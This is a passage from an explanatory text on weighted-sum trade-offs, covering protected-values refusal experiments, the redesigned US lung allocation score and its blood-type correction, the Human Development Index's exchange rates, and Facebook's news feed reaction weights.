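People may also refuse a trade-off because they object to the question. Fiske and Tetlock write in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it morally offensive, as well as difficult, to put a price on their children, their friendships or their loyalty to their country. On this account, the trade violates the relationship, so a person may refuse to name any figure.

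### Refusals that soften

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, challenged such refusals in seven experiments. They first read 13 situations to 50 students and asked whether each could ever be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. The students answered "never" 57 percent of the time. The figure ranged from 28 percent for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill many dolphins to 90 percent for a company dumping its trash in a river.

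In a later experiment with 63 people, some participants tried to think of a benefit that would justify each act. Among those who did this for only half the situations, refusals fell from 48 to 34 percent for the situations they thought about and stayed at about 46 percent for the rest. When people found an exception to a refusal, they withdrew the refusal about half the time. But most exceptions traded a value for more of the same value, such as losing some species to save others, which doesn't show how much money a species is worth. In another experiment, a similar request lowered the overall share of refusals only from 57 to 54 percent.

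Changing the stakes had a larger effect. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as regulators and decide whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant. The table shows how often they approved it when the benefit was certain. The last column covers cases where a participant also said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or unacceptable even then.

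| Chance of harm | Approval without a refusal | Approval despite a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

An infinite weight would rule out every one of these risks, since any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinite. The approvals in the last column therefore contradict it, unless people treat a chance of 1 in 10 million as zero. To address that possibility, Baron and Leshner ran another experiment with 52 people and varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. People were more willing to accept an act that violated a protected value when the amount of harm was smaller, and this effect did not differ significantly from the effect for ordinary values.

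The order of the questions also mattered. People accepted acts against protected values 36 percent of the time when they judged specific risks before stating their principles, compared with 18 percent when they stated their principles first. Wording may matter too, since a questioner can often describe the same outcome as preventing a loss or making a gain. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that some people are more willing to sacrifice a protected value to prevent a loss than to make a gain.

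Other experiments found firmer refusals. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, described environmental choices in positive or negative terms. The wording clearly influenced people with few protected values but had no effect on people with strong ones. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, asked about trade-offs in two ways and found the usual insensitivity to quantity with only one of them. How absolute a protected value looks therefore depends partly on how the survey asks about it.

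### What a refusal can mean

A person who refuses to trade one value for another may give one of them infinite weight, may have no exchange rate between them (as in the philosophical cases discussed earlier), or may be protesting against the question. A single refusal looks the same in all three cases, but the answers to follow-up questions should differ.

| Follow-up | Infinite weight | No exchange rate | Protest |
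|---|---|---|---|
| Make the harm tiny and the benefit large | Still refuses | Accepts once the benefit is clearly greater | Still refuses if the question asks for a price |
| Offer two policies without asking for a price | Always protects the same value | Hesitates, or changes answers between sessions | Chooses, and may accept the trade |
| Improve one option slightly | Ignores it unless it affects the protected value | Often stays undecided | Responds if the form of the question is acceptable |

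The wheat experiment used the first kind of follow-up, and many people who had refused the trade-off then accepted it. More than half still refused, even at the lowest risk, and some of them may have had a nearly infinite weight. Surveys of environmental values already use a version of the second follow-up. When people won't say what a forest is worth, researchers ask them to say yes or no to a stated amount.

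Conflicts between two protected values provide another test. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being the US president and having to cut one of two government programmes. When participants had called both programmes protected, they said 66 percent of the time that neither cut would be immoral, and 7 percent of the time that both would be wrong. Infinite weights on both would have made these choices impossible. But in 23 percent of the cases people said such choices can always be avoided, so some may have kept their principles by denying the conflict.

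Some refusals don't fit any of the three explanations. Suppose that opening a dam would save 20 species of fish but drive 2 others extinct. With an infinite weight on species, opening the dam scores higher because fewer species are lost. But people with more protected values were less willing to cause harm to prevent a greater harm of the same kind, with a correlation of −0.35. This supports Baron and Spranca's view that protected values are often rules about one's own actions. No weight on the number of surviving species, however large, can express such a rule. A designer would have to forbid the act directly or score the system's own destructive acts as a separate value.

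## Weighted sums in public use: organ allocation, development rankings and news feeds

Public bodies and companies have to rank patients, countries and posts whether or not people can give stable weights. Where the formula is public, outsiders can compare the weights with what happened. These records are limited evidence because each formula has only one history and other things usually changed at the same time. Formulas that cause trouble also attract more attention than those that work well, so we can't infer from a few well-known cases how often weighted sums fail.

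### Ranking patients for lungs

Until March 2023, the US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sorted people waiting for a lung into 36 classes, mostly by age, blood type and distance from the donor, and ranked them only within each class. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, describe the problem with this near-lexicographic rule: a very urgent patient with a compatible blood type, 251 nautical miles from the donor, could not move ahead of a much healthier patient 249 miles away whose blood type was identical to the donor's.

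The network replaced the classes with a weighted sum of ratings. Each rating runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 100. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

| Attribute | Weight in 2023 | Weight in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.7 |
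| Antibodies that rule out some donors | 5 | 4.7 |
| Height | 5 | 4.7 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.9 |
| Has donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

Some ratings follow curves. The Health Resources and Services Administration, or HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, gives the formulas in a guide updated in May 2026. The urgency rating is

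(25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24

where d is the number of days the patient can expect to live during the next year without a transplant. With the 2026 weights, a fall in d from 365 to 265 adds 1.4 points, and a fall from 100 to 0 adds 14.4. The committee chose this shape to separate the most urgent patients from one another.

Even so, other attributes can outweigh urgency. In HRSA's worked examples, a 16-year-old expected to live 347 of the next 365 days without a transplant scores 67.6, while a 69-year-old expected to live 200 days scores 40.7. Even with no expected days left, the older patient would score only 61.1. These two would hardly compete for the same lungs, since one is 91 cm tall and the other 195 cm, but their scores show how much urgency the other points can offset.

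### Where the lung weights came from

The network first analyzed past rankings to find the weights that would reproduce its old rules. The analysis gave proximity 81 percent, medical priority 10 percent, blood type 5 percent and age 4 percent. But Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, notes that the 81 percent comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, proximity's weight was far below 81 percent, though still the largest.

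The network then invited the public to compare the attributes in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). The 196 people who answered spent eight minutes on average; 44 percent were transplant hospital professionals and 31 percent were patients. The Lung Committee did the same exercise and, after seeing the public's results, prepared to repeat it (OPTN, 2020). OPTN (2021) gives the final figures.

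| Attribute | Public, all groups counted equally | Committee, final | Adopted for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 18% | 29% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 13% | 25% |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 18% | 17% | 15% |
| Under 18 | 22% | 31% | 20% |
| Earlier living donor | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 6% | 10% |

The committee had given prior living donors a weight of 9 percent before it repeated the exercise. Its members may have learned something from the public or from each other, or they may never have had a firm weight. The groups also disagreed, as staff of organ recovery organizations ranked prior living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last.

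The adopted weights match neither set of answers. The committee also used simulations of ten sets of weights and an analysis by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) of how much improvement was possible on each goal. The analysis found, for example, that raising the weight on age above 30 percent would not help children any further.

A larger weakness is that the public rated how important each factor was, and people tend to answer such questions without thinking about ranges. The committee was developing the rating scales separately, at the same time, so an answer about the importance of a patient's biology didn't determine how many points any patient would get for it.

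### Five points that were worth half a point

Patients with blood type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The old rules generally offered an organ to patients with the identical blood type first. The new score dropped that priority and gave points according to x, the share of donors whose blood type rules them out for the patient:

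rating = (100^x − 1)/99

For type O, x is 0.5, so the rating is only 0.091. Swanner (2023) explains in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* that the committee had put blood type, antibodies and height on the same steep curve to favour patients with the fewest possible donors. Someone whose antibodies rule out 99 percent of donors gets nearly the full 5 points on that curve. But no blood type rules out more than half of donors, so nobody could get more than 0.455 of the 5 points for blood type.

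Twenty-five points correspond to 1,826 days of expected survival after a transplant, so type O's 0.41-point advantage over type A equalled 30 days. A type A patient expected to live that much longer after the operation ranked level with an otherwise identical type O patient, even though the type A patient could also accept lungs from type A donors.

In the first three months, transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, while transplants for every other blood type rose. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients dropped from 86.3 to 67.5 percent. Type O patients made up about half the waiting list throughout, but their share of transplants fell from 45.8 to 35.4 percent, and those who received a transplant were in more urgent need at the time than recipients with other blood types.

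The network corrected the scale in September 2023 and left the weight at 5. It divided x by 0.5, the highest value for any blood type, and used a gentler curve with a base of 25 instead of 100.

| Blood type | Points at launch | Points after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.455 | 5.000 |
| B | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

Type O's advantage over type A rose from 30 to 343 days of expected survival. The committee would have needed a nominal weight of about 55 to give type O patients 5 points on the old curve, because the effect of a weight depends on the scale it is applied to.

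This is only part of the explanation. The simulations had predicted more transplants for type O patients under every set of weights, so the committee worried that a higher weight would favour them too much. The modellers later found that their program had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. A correct simulation might well have revealed the problem before launch. Ending priority for identical blood types also contributed, and a weighted sum could have included points for an identical match.

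In *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) compared 2,803 adult patients from before the correction with 2,759 from after it, with some patients in both groups. After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, the transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 13 to 47 percent). It was still the lowest of the four blood types, at about half the rate for type A before the correction.

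They also estimated what would have happened if the corrected scale had applied from the start, with the total number of transplants held constant. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants and type A patients about 49 fewer. Total deaths on the waiting list would have stayed at about 105, with 4.6 fewer among type O patients and 4.1 more among type A patients. The correction would therefore mainly have moved risk from type O to type A patients. That may be fairer, but we can't tell from the number of deaths.

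The new score did well on other measures. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the network's six-month report found 11.2 percent more lung transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, even though transplants for type O patients had fallen from 646 to 601. Changes in the supply of donors may account for part of these differences, since the report compares different periods. But these results are no reason to go back to the 36 classes.

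### More weight on distance, and a pause for kidneys

The score determines who should get the next offer, but the organizations that place organs sometimes skip patients on the list. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* reports that skipping increased after the new score launched. The network's board responded by raising the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 and cutting the other weights in proportion. Commenters on the proposal say that the board voted on 20 November 2025 and that the Lung Committee unanimously opposed the change. A patient group also reports the committee's unanimous opposition in Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation*. HRSA (2026) announced in May that the new weights were in effect as an emergency measure, with public comment open until 3 July.

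The five extra points raise efficiency's weight by 59 percent relative to every other attribute, because the other weights shrink. The board also replaced the distance scale, so the weights alone don't show how distance now trades off against the other attributes. On the new scale, a patient loses 0.15 points when the distance goes from 250 to 400 nautical miles, and another 9 points when it goes from 400 to 1,000. Those 600 miles count for nearly twice as much as having type O blood, and the same as 696 days of expected survival after a transplant.

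It is unclear how much the weights contributed to the original problem. HRSA reports a correlation, and expects the change to reduce the skipping of patients but not end it. One anonymous commenter, a transplant physician, claims that skipping had already declined under public scrutiny before the new weights took effect. If so, enforcing the old ranking might have been enough.

The kidney plan uses the same framework, and the surveys of kidney choices in the previous section suggest that its weights may be hard to measure. OPTN (2022) reports a public weighting exercise with 431 participants. The plan was still in development when Temple (2025) presented it for comment in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*. HRSA states in *A Year in Review* (2026) that it directed the network to pause related work on such scores until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation.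 Meanwhile, a working group has drafted a separate, faster procedure for hard-to-place kidneys.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ranks countries by an index of three components: length of life, education and income. Each has a score from 0 to 1, which we can call L, E and Y. Until 2010 the index was their average,

(L + E + Y)/3

and since then it has been their geometric mean,

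(L·E·Y)^(1/3)

This is the product rule with equal powers. UNDP weighted the three components equally because it considered them equally important, not because of a survey. In its *Human Development Report 2010*, UNDP explained that under the old formula a good score on one component could fully make up for a bad score on another. It wanted a poor result on any component to show in the total.

China was the report's worked example. Its life expectancy was 73.5 years, on a scale from 20 to 83.2, so L = 53.5/63.2 = 0.847. Its education score was 0.589. Income per person was $7,263, on a logarithmic scale from $163 to $108,211, which gives

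Y = ln(7,263/163) / ln(108,211/163) = 0.584

China's geometric mean is 0.663, close to the ordinary average of 0.673, because its scores are fairly even. Zimbabwe, with a life expectancy of 47 years and an income of $176, scored about 0.43 for length of life, 0.52 for education and 0.01 for income. Its average would have been 0.32, but its geometric mean was 0.14.

Martin Ravallion, an economist then at the World Bank, objected to the exchange rates behind these numbers in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). To find them, we can ask how much annual income per person makes up for one year less of life expectancy. Write y for income and e for life expectancy. On the 2010 scales, the average gives about 0.103·y, and the geometric mean gives

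y·ln(y/163) / (e − 20)

| Country in the 2010 report | One year of life, average | One year of life, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $18 | $0.50 |
| China | $747 | $515 |
| Qatar | $8,200 | $8,800 |

Under the new formula, a rise of about 50 cents in annual income per person could offset a one-year fall in Zimbabwe's life expectancy. Ravallion warned that a poor country whose health system collapsed could still move up the index with a little economic growth. He also thought the formula valued extra schooling far too highly.

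The rule gives the most weight to whichever score is closest to zero, which for Zimbabwe was income. How close it was depended on the minimum income used for the scale. With a minimum of $100 instead of $163, a level UNDP later adopted, a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been worth about $3.70, more than seven times as much. The old index let a high score on one value fully make up for a low score on another, while the new one is sensitive to where the scale starts. Neither problem involves a corner solution or a dent.

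Ravallion preferred a formula by Satya Chakravarty that gives each component diminishing returns and adds them up. Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who worked on the 2010 report, replied in *The HDI 2010: New Controversies, Old Critiques* (2011) that the index measures people's capabilities, not their welfare, so its exchange rates aren't prices for human life. Their point about what the index means is fair, but a government that tried to climb the ranking would still face the trade-off.

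Few governments set policy to maximize this index, and the index doesn't allocate anything by itself. A strange exchange rate can mislead readers about which country is doing better, but it doesn't push every decision towards gaining a few cents of income. A news feed's formula is under far more optimization pressure, because it chooses among many posts each time one of billions of users opens the feed.

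### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents in 2021 that describe how the feed scored posts. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported the points in *The Wall Street Journal* that September, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a significant comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people were. In simplified form, a post's score was a weighted sum: Facebook multiplied the predicted chance of each response by the points its staff had set for that response, then added the results.

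With invented predictions, a family photo and a provocative political claim might score as follows:

| Response | Family photo | Political claim |
|---|---|---|
| Like (1 point) | 20% → 0.20 | 5% → 0.05 |
| Angry reaction (5 points) | 0% → 0 | 4% → 0.20 |
| Significant comment (30 points) | 1% → 0.30 | 3% → 0.90 |
| Total | 0.50 | 1.15 |

The claim ranks above the photo, although the photo pleases four times as many people. Removing the points for anger lowers the claim's total to 0.95, which is still higher than the photo's. The photo ranks first only if a comment is also worth less than 7.5 points.

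According to the documents, Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxic content and violence were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards attacks. One party's staff estimated that their posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative. So the ranking also changed what people wrote, which added high-scoring posts to the pool being ranked.

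In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (*The Washington Post*, 2021), Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus traced the later changes. Facebook cut the angry reaction to 4 points in 2018 and to zero in September 2020, when it also set "love" and "sad" at 2. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were just as active. The company had also reduced the role of predicted reshares for posts on politics and health.

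If activity really didn't fall, the new feed had less misinformation and just as much activity, so the old feed was dominated on these measures. The simplest explanation is that the formula had no term for accuracy or civility, and comments were a poor measure of meaningful contact. These are errors of omission and measurement, which are different from the four failures. The feed resembles a corner solution in that the top position goes to the highest total, however small the lead. But the documents don't show that a correctly measured value fell to its minimum, or that any good compromise lay in a dent.

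Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed and that a ranking change wasn't their source. She also said the company was working to reduce the spread of posts that draw a disproportionate share of angry reactions. Her first point addresses a broader charge than the documents support, because a formula can spread more hostile posts without being the source of a country's divisions.

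For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, to give some users a chronological feed for three months in late 2020. These users saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes didn't change detectably. The angry reaction already had a weight of zero by then, so the experiment couldn't test the 2018 weights, but it does show that removing the ranking from a feed doesn't necessarily improve it.

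X, formerly Twitter, still uses weighted predictions in its newer feed. The code it published for that feed in January 2026 gives negative weights to responses such as blocking or reporting an author. The release omits the values of the weights, so readers can't work out how many likes offset one report.
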